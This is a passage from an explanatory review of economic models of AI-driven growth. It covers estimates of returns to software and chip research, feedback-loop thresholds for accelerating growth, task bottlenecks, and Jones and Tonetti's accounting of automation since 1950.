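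Software in general does not always improve at such rates. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of many families of algorithms over several decades. On very large datasets, nearly half of the families hardly improved. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled in less than a year. Some parts of AI software also have little room to improve. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

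### How much improvement each doubling of research buys

Fast software progress alone does not show that r is above 1, because research effort has also grown very fast. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have tripled each year, which makes r, the ratio of their growth rates, about 1.

The lowest of the main estimates of r is 0.83, for chess engines. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho report it in *Estimating Idea Production*, with a range that extends only just above 1. Estimates for AI are mostly higher. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compare several in their Epoch AI article *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort.

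| Software and source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI software, including better capabilities (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| AI software (Eth and Davidson) | none | 1 to 4 |

These are far above the figure of about a third for the whole economy, and some are above the dividing line. But Ho and Whitfill think the data behind them are weak. Counting only papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a kind of connection between layers that draws heavily on work in computer vision. Counting every paper on computer vision would overcorrect, since most have nothing to do with language.

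The other method uses OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Over that period, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and software improved about threefold a year, so r is just under 1, about half of the 1.89 from counting papers. This method leaves out academic researchers, whose ideas OpenAI also uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. The studies also assume that software progressed at a constant rate, because they have only an average, but the arrival of models that reason step by step may have sped it up.

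A further objection is that the estimates of r come from a period when computing power for experiments was also growing. Holding that computing power constant would cut all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates to about a third of their size and put every central value below 1.

Davidson and Houlden try to correct for such problems one at a time. They start from an r of about 1.4 for computer vision, which they consider the best data available.

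1. More efficient training also lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips. They count this as doubling the benefit, which raises r to 2.8.
2. Improvements made after the main training raise it to 4.
3. A fixed supply of computing power for experiments lowers it to 3.
4. The fixed scale of hardware lowers it to 1.7. This step relies on an OpenAI estimate that image classifiers doubled in efficiency every 16 months at a fixed level of capability, compared with nine months in Epoch AI's estimate.
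5. Returns to research will probably fall as software gets closer to its limits. They expect this to lower r to 1.2 by 2030.

Only the starting value is a direct estimate of r, and the range of 0.4 to 3.6 comes from dividing and multiplying the result by three. Changing one step can reverse the conclusion. If more capable models brought no extra benefit in step 1, the calculation would end at about 0.6. The conclusion therefore depends on the value of making AI researchers better relative to running more of them at the same ability.

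### Why better researchers may be worth more than extra ones

As Jones argued, education raises the quality of human researchers only once, because every generation has to start school from the beginning. If skills compounded, as they do in Robert Lucas's model, countries with more schooling would grow faster forever, and the long rise in American schooling during the twentieth century would have pushed up the growth rate. Jones finds neither effect in the growth data.

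The part of this argument that depends on starting again does not apply to software. Developers can copy a trained model and continue its training, or use its output to train the next model. They also keep the code and methods they used to build the original. The "education" of an AI that does research is therefore partly a stock of nonrival ideas, whereas most of a person's skill is lost when that person retires.

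This doesn't guarantee that quality will keep compounding. Each further improvement has to come from research, and researchers find the easier ones first. Software quality can grow exponentially only if r is at least 1, which the estimates neither establish nor rule out.

The equation at the start of this section measures software upgrades in copies, which implies that enough poor researchers can always match an excellent one. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill make the similar point that even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably change very little.

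Whether running more copies of an AI model can make up for lower ability depends partly on how easily someone can recognise a good result. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt. Ten thousand attempts should produce about ten correct proofs, and a computer can pick them out if they are in a form it can check. If the task is to choose the most promising direction for a year of research, ten thousand suggestions are far less useful, because finding out which of them are good could take most of the year.

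AI developers have generally behaved as if the quality of models matters more than the number of copies. Eth and Davidson compare two successors to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. GPT-3.5 Turbo had much the same abilities at a lower cost, while GPT-4 had new abilities. GPT-4 generated far more enthusiasm, and developers tend to build the most capable available model into their work.

The difference is hard to quantify. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many extra copies would be as useful as a doubling of training efficiency. Doubling it lets a company train a better model with the same computing power, and also cuts the cost of running that model by a factor of about 1.4. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the combined benefit is worth 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, while studies of how much productivity varies between people suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use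 2, which makes doubling training efficiency as useful as having four times as many copies.

Cunningham and colleagues give figures that allow another estimate. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their figures, one extra point is worth as much as 16 to 35 percent more copies, and doubling training efficiency adds about four and a half points. Doubling training efficiency is therefore worth between one and two doublings of copies, before counting any saving in running costs. This agrees fairly well with Davidson and Houlden but is weak support, because Cunningham and colleagues warn that their exchange rate between points and copies is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

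Better measurement could raise or lower estimates of r. If a small gain in intelligence makes researchers much more productive, the existing estimates are too low. But if research is supposed to improve intelligence itself, r would be lower, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, as Ho and Whitfill point out.

### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

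An exchange rate between ability and numbers also assumes that enough copies can do any task. Tadepalli drops this assumption and divides AI research into many tasks. AI can do a share f of them, and only people can do the rest. He holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so extra work on some tasks cannot fully make up for a shortage of work on others.

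Efficiency and capability then do different jobs. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on the tasks it can already do, and progress comes to depend on the people doing everything else. Even with unlimited computing power, research effort cannot exceed

human researchers ÷ (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61. At that value, halving the share of tasks that need people raises this limit almost sixfold, because the same people can give each remaining task twice as much attention and those tasks are a smaller part of the whole. If σ were 0, so that tasks could not replace each other at all, the limit would only double.

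If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same computing power has to cover them all. Growth slows because the AI workforce stays the same size while ideas keep getting harder to find, just as it does in Jones's model when the population is constant.

A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two returns to be above 1. For each doubling of cumulative research, the efficiency return is how many times efficiency doubles, and the capability return is how many times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles. The lower return decides the long-run outcome, so a very high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other. AI never takes over every task in this model, but acceleration is still possible as long as the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough.

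To calculate the efficiency return, Tadepalli combines the four estimates of software progress in the table above. He gives half the weight to the cost of running models, because that determines how many copies the chips can support, and divides the rest equally among the other three. The combined estimate is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, and the efficiency return is their ratio, 1.07.

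Capability is harder to measure because nobody outside the companies has a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses task length instead.

1. METR measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days.
2. Part of that progress came from larger training runs, which cannot continue on fixed hardware. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of it to software.
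3. To turn longer tasks into a larger share of research, he needs to know how much work consists of long tasks. He uses the times that skilled people took on 96 of METR's tasks. Above four hours, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that previously needed people.
4. Software progress alone then shrinks the human share at a continuous rate of about 1.16 a year. With σ at 0.61, the rate needed to keep up with research effort is only about 0.34. The ratio, before rounding, is 3.45.

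By these figures, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient and raises the limit set by human-only tasks about 11-fold. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range based on the published evidence.

| | Efficiency return | Capability return |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Median of the simulations | 1.07 | 2.01 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
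| Share of simulations above 1 | 56% | 85% |

Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations, so progress accelerated. In 37 percent only the capability return was high enough, in 7 percent only the efficiency return was, and in the remaining 7 percent neither was. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent depends on ranges he chose to span the evidence, so it is not the probability of an acceleration. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because its return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations.

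The efficiency return is so close to 1 that lowering it by 6 or 7 percent would prevent an acceleration. Small choices about the data can also change the outcome. The return would be 1.26 if the very low estimate, which counts only gains independent of scale, were dropped and its weight shared among the others, and about 0.1 if that estimate were used alone. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, whereas knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent.

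The estimate of the capability return is less reliable than it looks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so the calculation extends a pattern in a few long tasks to research projects that may take months. If the fit includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the time horizon gives AI only about 30 percent of the remaining work, and the capability return falls to about 1.4 with the other central values unchanged. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, which makes them easier to hand over to AI than a research problem that nobody has yet defined.

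The two figures also cover different periods. The staff growth figure mainly covers the years since late 2022, while the figure for the fall in running costs covers less than two years from April 2024. If efficiency improved unusually fast in that shorter period, the estimated efficiency return is too high.

Tadepalli's model counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power for training new models or for experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of either would stop an acceleration that his two conditions allow. Progress could also speed up if an AI chose research directions better than any human. Such an AI would count as more efficient under his definition, but his data track the cost of reaching a fixed score and would not reflect the improvement.

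## When combined feedback loops make growth keep accelerating

Estimates of the software loop's strength are too close to the threshold for acceleration to settle whether it would accelerate with a fixed stock of chips. But AI can also do research on chips, and it can do ordinary paid work that earns money to buy more of them. Together, these loops might keep growth accelerating even if none was strong enough by itself.

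The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that machines might design better machines. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues complain that economists were slow to take this idea seriously. They describe an earlier model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which whether a machine's self-improvement slows down or accelerates towards infinity depends on a single number. Their own model, from a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, replaces that number with feedback among several sectors.

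### Building up the loops

The number of AI copies is a product of three things:

AI copies = money invested in chips × computing power per dollar × software efficiency

The middle term covers chip research, where r is 5. If AI does 10 percent of the tasks in that research, a 1 percent rise in the number of copies raises research effort by 0.1 percent and eventually raises computing power per dollar by 0.5 percent. The better chips run 0.5 percent more copies, which lead to another 0.25 percent, then 0.125 percent, and so on as the gains shrink toward zero. Each trip around the loop returns half of what went in. This fraction is the strength of the loop, and it equals r × f. When it is above 1, each trip returns more than the last.

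If AI does all the research in both software and chips, and r is only 0.6 for each, neither field could accelerate alone. But doubling the number of AI copies makes software about 1.5 times as efficient and chips about 1.5 times as good. These gains multiply, so the same investment then runs about 2.3 times as many copies. Because this is more than double, the combined loop accelerates, with a strength of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

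Strengths add in this way because both technologies act through the number of AI copies. Technologies can also help each other directly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of better chips powering better chip-design tools. In such a loop, the strengths multiply. If chips that are 1 percent better lead to design tools that are 2 percent better, and each 1 percent improvement in the tools makes chips 0.6 percent better, then the original 1 percent improvement in chips leads to a further 1.2 percent improvement in chips.

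The remaining part is output, which pays for more machines. Suppose labour has a weight of 0.6 in production, roughly the share of income that goes to workers, and machines have a weight of 0.4. An extra 1 percent of output pays for 1 percent more machines, which add 0.4 percent to output, then 0.16 percent, and so on. Including the original 1 percent, the total is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 percent. This loop exists without any AI, and with a strength of 0.4 it magnifies growth but can't make it accelerate.

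AI strengthens it in two ways.

1. Copies do a share f of the work in ordinary production. One percent more copies then raises output by 0.6 × f percent directly, and the extra machines this pays for magnify the gain by 1 ÷ 0.6. The two labour shares cancel, which leaves f.
2. Copies do a share f of the research that raises TFP. One percent more copies raises TFP by r × f percent, and the extra machines magnify this gain too. Here nothing cancels, so the effect on output is r × f ÷ 0.6.

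If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, higher output buys more chips in the same proportion, and they run more copies. Adding up all the effects gives the condition that Davidson and colleagues derive. Growth is super-exponential when

f(output) + r(software) × f(software) + r(hardware) × f(hardware) + [r(TFP) × f(TFP) ÷ labour share] > 1

The left-hand side is the percentage by which the number of copies eventually grows, after one trip around all the loops, for each 1 percent added at the start.

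### Just below and just above the threshold

Davidson and colleagues use returns of about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for TFP, with a labour share of 0.6. The table applies these values to two economies in which AI does the same share of tasks everywhere.

| Contribution to the strength of the loop | AI does 12 percent of tasks | AI does 14 percent of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production of output | 0.12 | 0.14 |
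| Software research | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Hardware research | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| TFP research | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.90 | 1.05 |

At 12 percent, an extra 1 percent of copies leads to another 0.90 percent, then 0.82, then 0.74. The gains keep shrinking and add up to about 10 percent. At 14 percent, the same start leads to another 1.05 percent, then 1.11, then 1.17, and by the thirteenth trip around the loop the gain is twice the original 1 percent. About two-thirds of the feedback's strength in both economies comes from hardware research.

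The economy just below the threshold is already unlike any in history, which makes it less surprising that two more percentage points of automation change the outcome so much. The same equations give this economy's long-run growth rate if the population grows by 1 percent a year.

| Share of tasks AI does in every sector | Long-run growth of total output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% a year |
| 5 percent | 2.3% |
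| 8 percent | 3.6% |
| 10 percent | 5.6% |
| 12 percent | 14% |
| 14 percent | no constant rate |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that 8 percent automation would double long-run growth, which is close to what the table shows. Most of the increase in long-run growth comes in the last few percentage points of automation before the threshold. Growth would not jump when an economy crossed the threshold. An economy just past it may take many decades to reach a singularity, and for a long time it could grow more slowly than the 12 percent economy eventually does.

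The threshold depends on which sectors AI works in.

| Where AI does research or other work | Share of tasks it must do |
|---|---|
| All sectors | 13 percent |
| Software and hardware research only | 17 percent |
| Hardware research only | 20 percent |
| Software research only | about 100 percent |

Automating TFP research alone would never be enough to make growth keep accelerating. Even if AI did all of this research, the strength of the feedback loop would be at most 0.32 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.53, which fits Trammell and Korinek's doubts about automating general research in isolation. Automating all of production and nothing else would put the economy exactly at the threshold for accelerating growth.

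Automating hardware research has by far the largest effect. Davidson and colleagues write in their summary that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating a task in final goods production, but the values above give a ratio of five. Ten is closer to the ratio between hardware research and TFP research.

Forethought's earlier and less formal assessment, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, ranked the loops differently. It gave the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65 percent, and the production of more chips about 80 percent. A 50 percent chance for software is consistent with a return of about 1. A return of 5 for hardware would justify much more confidence than 65 percent if that estimate were reliable, so the 65 percent figure presumably allowed for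 doubt about it.

### Six, nine or sixteen years

The condition determines whether growth keeps accelerating, but not how soon the acceleration would become noticeable. To estimate the timing, Davidson and colleagues ran simple simulations calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. The middle column below shows the result of applying the condition to each case.

| Share of tasks AI does | Strength of the loop | Time to a singularity |
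|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5 percent of everything else | 1.33 | about 6 years |
| 20 percent in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 years |
| 15 percent in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 years |

The paper's text swaps the last two times, but the note to its figure gives them in the order shown here, and it would be odd for more automation to lead to a longer time.

The strength of a feedback loop isn't enough to forecast how soon growth will accelerate. Full automation of software research reaches the same point three years sooner than 20 percent automation everywhere, even though its loop is weaker. This is probably because software already improves quickly and a fully automated software sector gets the whole benefit of every extra copy, while output and general technology respond slowly.

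The equations must stop applying before a singularity, so the simulations are informative only about the years leading up to it, and only if their inputs are roughly right.

### How much the economy invests

The simulated economies invest at high rates, which affects the dates but not the thresholds. If an economy puts a constant share of its output into chips, whether 2 percent or 20 percent, chip spending grows exactly as fast as output, so the threshold does not depend on the size of the share. A higher share does fill data centres sooner, and it strongly affects the early years of a simulation. The US share in early 2026 was only 1.4 percent.

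*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that GATE, Epoch AI's own model of automation and the economy, supports far larger AI investments than companies were making. If AI can really replace workers, the high investment needed for growth to keep accelerating could therefore result from the acceleration itself and need not be an extra assumption. Investors would still have to expect the acceleration beforehand, and lenders would have to finance the investment.

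Appendix C of the paper also contains a slower calibration, a useful corrective to the six-year figure. If everything in the model, including investment and research, ran at half the pace, every timeline would double, from six years to 12 and from 16 to 32, but the thresholds would not change. Slowing just one part, such as investment, would cause a smaller delay. Someone who finds six years absurd might still accept the 13 percent threshold, since the evidence for the two is separate.

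Construction delays are harder to include in smooth growth equations, which assume that a gain at any moment starts producing further gains at once. Improved software can contribute to AI research almost immediately, but hardware improvements usually have to wait for years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues note. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years.

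*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if every trip around the loop takes some minimum time, growth can still be super-exponential but can never reach a singularity. Suppose that a trip takes two years and the loop's strength is 1.33. If the first trip doubles the number of copies, the second multiplies it by 2.5, the third by 3.4 and the fourth by 5.1. After eight years there are almost 90 times as many copies, and although growth keeps accelerating, the number is finite at every date.

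### The return to software research

The value of about 1 for software's return is weakly supported, because the studies behind it disagree and rely on poor measures of research effort. The exact value matters little in the scenario where AI does an equal share of every sector's tasks, because software then supplies less than a seventh of the loop's strength. Lowering the return to 0.35 raises the threshold only from 13 to 14.5 percent, and raising it to 1.9, the highest central estimate for AI software, lowers the threshold to 12 percent.

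The six-year simulation is much more fragile because software supplies 1.00 of its total feedback strength of 1.33. If the true return to software were below about 0.67, growth would not keep accelerating.

Experiments' need for computing power could push the return that low. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* cuts the return to a third to correct for a fixed stock of chips, based on an estimate that computing power makes up about two-thirds of the input to AI research and researchers the rest. This constraint is weaker in the combined model, because hardware research and higher output keep adding computing power for experiments.

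To see by how much, take the six-year case again, with AI doing all of software research and 5 percent of everything else. For each 1 percent of extra copies:

1. Better chips and higher output together add 0.33 percent to computing power.
2. Two-thirds of that increase, or 0.22 percent, reaches software through additional experiments.
3. The extra copies themselves now make up only a third of the research input, so they improve software by 0.33 percent.

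The total is 0.88, just short of the 1 needed for growth to keep accelerating. It would pass 1 if AI did a little over 6 percent of the tasks in other sectors instead of 5 percent. A shortage of computing power for experiments could therefore prevent an acceleration in software alone but hardly change the outcome once chips are part of the loop. The outcome would then depend heavily on the figure for hardware.

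### The return to hardware research

That figure comes from the data on transistor density that Bloom and colleagues used. The number of AI copies depends on a slightly different measure, how much useful computation a dollar buys. The next table gives the thresholds for lower returns, with all other values unchanged.

| Return to hardware research | Possible reason for this value | Threshold, all sectors | Threshold, hardware research only |
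|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Transistor density | 13 percent | 20 percent |
| 3.3 | The chip industry's TFP in place of density | 17 percent | 30 percent |
| 2.5 | Usefulness rises with the square root of density | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| 1 | Hardware research is no better than software research | 28 percent | 100 percent |

Even in the bottom row, the all-sector threshold is far below full automation. It is less certain that automating a fifth of hardware research would be enough by itself, because halving the return doubles the hardware threshold, and the estimate of the return could easily be off by a factor of two.

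Recent data on AI chips partly support the calibration, though the simulation's growth rate for computing power per dollar, 37 percent a year, looks slightly low. Epoch AI finds that computing power per dollar grew about 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. This three-year average is a shaky guide, because growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives nearly the same rate, since Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016.

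As in software, though, fast progress does not show that the return is high. If research on AI chips has been growing 7 percent a year, as chip research did historically, then 49 percent growth implies a return of about 6. If it has been growing 25 percent a year, the return is less than 2. The faster rate is hard to dismiss while so much money is going into the industry. Prices add to the uncertainty, because Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including a high profit margin, but values Google's and Amazon's at roughly what the companies pay to have them made. A shift from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's would therefore look like technical progress even if nobody had designed a better chip.

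### Can AI do a fifth of hardware research?

By late 2026, AI was helping to design chips. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the industry, reports that AI is cutting the usual design cycle from 18 to 24 months to less than a year. OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to get their Jalapeño chip ready for manufacture. OpenAI is also working with Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, on a specialised model that will operate the design tools itself, according to *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026).

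A shorter cycle doesn't establish what share of the tasks AI performs, and AI still does badly on harder tests. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* describes a benchmark on which the best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6 percent. That score isn't comparable to the 20 percent threshold, because it is a success rate on a set of problems chosen to be difficult. The threshold applies to the share of all hardware research that AI carries out, weighted by importance, and that share includes tasks nobody would put in a test because AI took them over long ago.

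Design is also only part of hardware research. The density figures behind the return of 5 also reflect decades of work on manufacturing processes and equipment. If design were half of hardware research and AI did none of the rest, AI would have to do 40 percent of design tasks to reach 20 percent overall. Training AI for design work is difficult because, as Huxiu explains, companies keep most real designs to themselves.

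### The assumption about substitution

All the thresholds assume that σ is 1, which is generous when the number of AI copies becomes very large. Suppose AI does 20 percent of research tasks and its copies outnumber human researchers a million to one. With σ at 1, total research effort is 16 times what people could manage alone. If the tasks could not replace one another at all, the gain would be only 25 percent, because people would still have to do the other 80 percent of tasks and could only move all their time to them. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, total effort would be at most about 1.8 times what people could manage alone.

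With σ below 1, each new batch of copies contributes less than the last, and an economy with a fixed share of automated tasks eventually drops back below the threshold. Automating 13 percent of tasks would then accelerate growth only temporarily. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important but leave them out of the baseline for simplicity. In an extension, they find that growth can still keep accelerating if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Davidson and Korinek, call this evidence indirect because nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

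## Tasks that AI cannot do, and other bottlenecks

When σ is below 1, a shortage of one kind of work can hold back everything else. That work is then a weak link, as making a rubber seal was for the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke up in 1986 because the seal failed, and better engines would not have saved it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this idea to AI. In its model, producing goods and finding new ideas both take many tasks. Machines take over some of the tasks and people do the rest. If σ is below 1, growth depends on the tasks that improve slowly, described in the paper as "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and these tasks take up a growing share of the economy's spending. The economist William Baumol noticed this pattern in 1967. Farming and manufacturing became much more productive, and their share of GDP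 often fell as a result, while slower-improving sectors such as many services took a larger share.

### Why free software would add only about 2 percent to output

Suppose software accounts for 2 percent of the economy and everything else for 98 percent. Write S for the amount of software relative to today, and measure output Y relative to today as well. The algebra is simplest when σ is 0.5, because output is then a kind of average in which the scarcest things count most:

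1/Y = 0.98 + 0.02/S

1. Today S is 1, so the right-hand side is 1 and so is output.
2. If AI makes ten times as much software, the right-hand side falls to 0.982 and output rises by 1.8 percent.
3. If software becomes free and unlimited, the last term disappears. The right-hand side is 0.98, and output is 2 percent higher than today.

If σ were 1, the equation would be Y = S^0.02. Ten times as much software would raise output by 4.7 percent, and unlimited software would make output unlimited.

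Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. If a group of tasks makes up a share s of the economy's costs and machines become infinitely good at them, output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table applies this formula to software and to all work that could be done remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third of GDP.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
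|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

The gains in the last column are too low because the formula holds the output of every other task fixed, as if the displaced office workers stopped working. If they could all do the remaining physical work as well as the people already doing it, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19. That would still be a one-time gain.

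### How low σ might be

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Nobody has measured σ directly for the whole economy, so they rely on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. A meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues estimates the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines at 0.3, Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates include cases where firms replace workers by automating new tasks, so σ between a fixed set of tasks should be lower.

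Chips now have tens of millions of times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Jones and Tonetti point out that this is consistent with a σ below 1, because anything that becomes abundant then loses value faster than its quantity grows. But the fall is surprisingly small. If σ were 0.3 and the set of tasks were fixed, each doubling of computing relative to total output would cut the share to about a fifth. Either computers kept taking over new tasks, as Jones and Tonetti believe, or σ is closer to 1 than they assume.

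### When the model still gives a singularity

Suppose that people must always do tasks worth 5 percent of the economy, such as looking after a confused patient at night, while machines do everything else without limit. Output would rise 3.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.3, and 20-fold if it were 0.5. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

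The outcome is completely different if machines do everything. The slides for Aghion and Jones's chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, cover two cases.

In the first, machines do all the work of producing goods, so output is technology times the number of machines. Output growth then equals technology growth, plus the saving rate times output per machine, minus the share of machines that wear out each year. An economy might save 20 percent of its output, get 40 cents of output a year from each dollar of machines, and lose 5 percent of its machines to wear each year. If its technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 1 + 8 − 5 = 4 percent. Once technology has doubled, the contribution from saving rises from 8 to 16, and output grows by 12 percent. Growth keeps rising, but output remains finite at every date.

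In the second case, machines do all the research, though people still help to produce goods. The number of machines grows roughly in line with technology, so

growth of A = δ × (machines) × A^(−β), which behaves like A^(1−β)

This reaches infinity at a finite date if β is below 1, or equivalently if r is above 1. The same condition applies to the software loop, and by most estimates the economy as a whole does not meet it.

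In an intermediate case, machines take over a constant share of the remaining human tasks each year, so people always have some tasks left but can concentrate on fewer of them. If that share is 2 percent and σ is 0.3, automation adds about 2.9 percentage points to the growth of research effort, because the gain is the rate of automation divided by 1 − σ. With r at 0.32, technology would grow about 0.9 percent a year even if the number of researchers never rose again. Continuing automation can therefore partly replace population growth. As Aghion and Jones note, this example assumes that automation happens at just the right rate and doesn't explain why it should.

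### How much automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti measure that rate for the American economy and then ask how much past growth depended on it.

Their accounting starts with a surprising result, which is that automation adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens. A car maker replaces a welder with a robot when the robot becomes as cheap as the welder, so on the first day it saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards. If the robot improves 3.6 percent a year and the welder doesn't improve at all, the robot does twice as much work after 20 years. Jones and Tonetti express this as

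TFP growth = general progress + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

General progress includes any improvement in how well people do their own tasks. For American private business since 1950, the numbers are 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, allowing for rounding. Almost all of the growth comes from the second term, 0.35 × 3.6.

To separate the two terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines took over tasks. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that looks up sources and writes reports.

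1. They asked it for a list of 100 or more essential tasks in an industry. Each task had to exist both in 1950 and today, and people had to be able to do it in principle. "Till the soil" qualifies, whether the farmer uses a hand tool, an ox or a tractor guided by satellite.
2. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did in a given year, at ten-year intervals.
3. The average over all the tasks gives f, the automated share.

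They also assume that the tasks firms automate tend to use more labour than average. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to expect this when he observed that machines can easily do many things that people find hard, such as long calculations, but do poorly at things like walking.

| Year | Tasks done by machines | Share of income paid to capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% |
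| 2000 | 72% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% |

Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The last column is further evidence that σ is below 1. In a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, where σ is 1, capital's share of income equals the weight of the automated tasks. If capital's share had risen from a third to two-thirds with TFP growing at 1.3 percent, growth in income per person would have doubled from about 2 to 4 percent a year. In fact, capital's share did not rise to two-thirds, and growth did not double. By 2023, people did only 19 percent of the tasks, but those tasks were scarce enough to earn them 58 percent of the income.

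Jones and Tonetti then imagine that automation stopped in 1950. Machines keep improving at the tasks they already did but take over no new ones. Their work becomes so cheap that capital's share of income falls to almost nothing, and further improvement adds little to growth. TFP growth averages about 0.2 percent a year instead of 1.2, a loss of 87 percent. In the industries where Jones and Tonetti stop automation in 1987 instead, the loss is 57 percent in motor vehicles, 50 percent in retail and software, and 20 percent in computers.

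The 87 percent loss depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT reported, then machines improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and general progress accounts for almost all growth. Jones and Tonetti don't give the lost growth in that case. They call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to find its margin of error. Changing σ has less effect. The loss is 57 percent at a σ of 0.1 and 134 percent at 0.5. A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen without automation.

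Their figures have also changed between drafts. In February 2026, the summary of their talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributed around half of past growth to automation. An abstract that month on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), reported machines improving at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people and general progress combined. The 87 percent figure comes from the 29 March draft, which is marked preliminary.

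### Growth of 2.5 percent, or infinite income by 2060

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let research speed up automation. The economy spends a constant share of its output on research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and output rises. They set λ to 1 and β to 3, close to the estimates of Bloom and colleagues.

In the first projection, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are only 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

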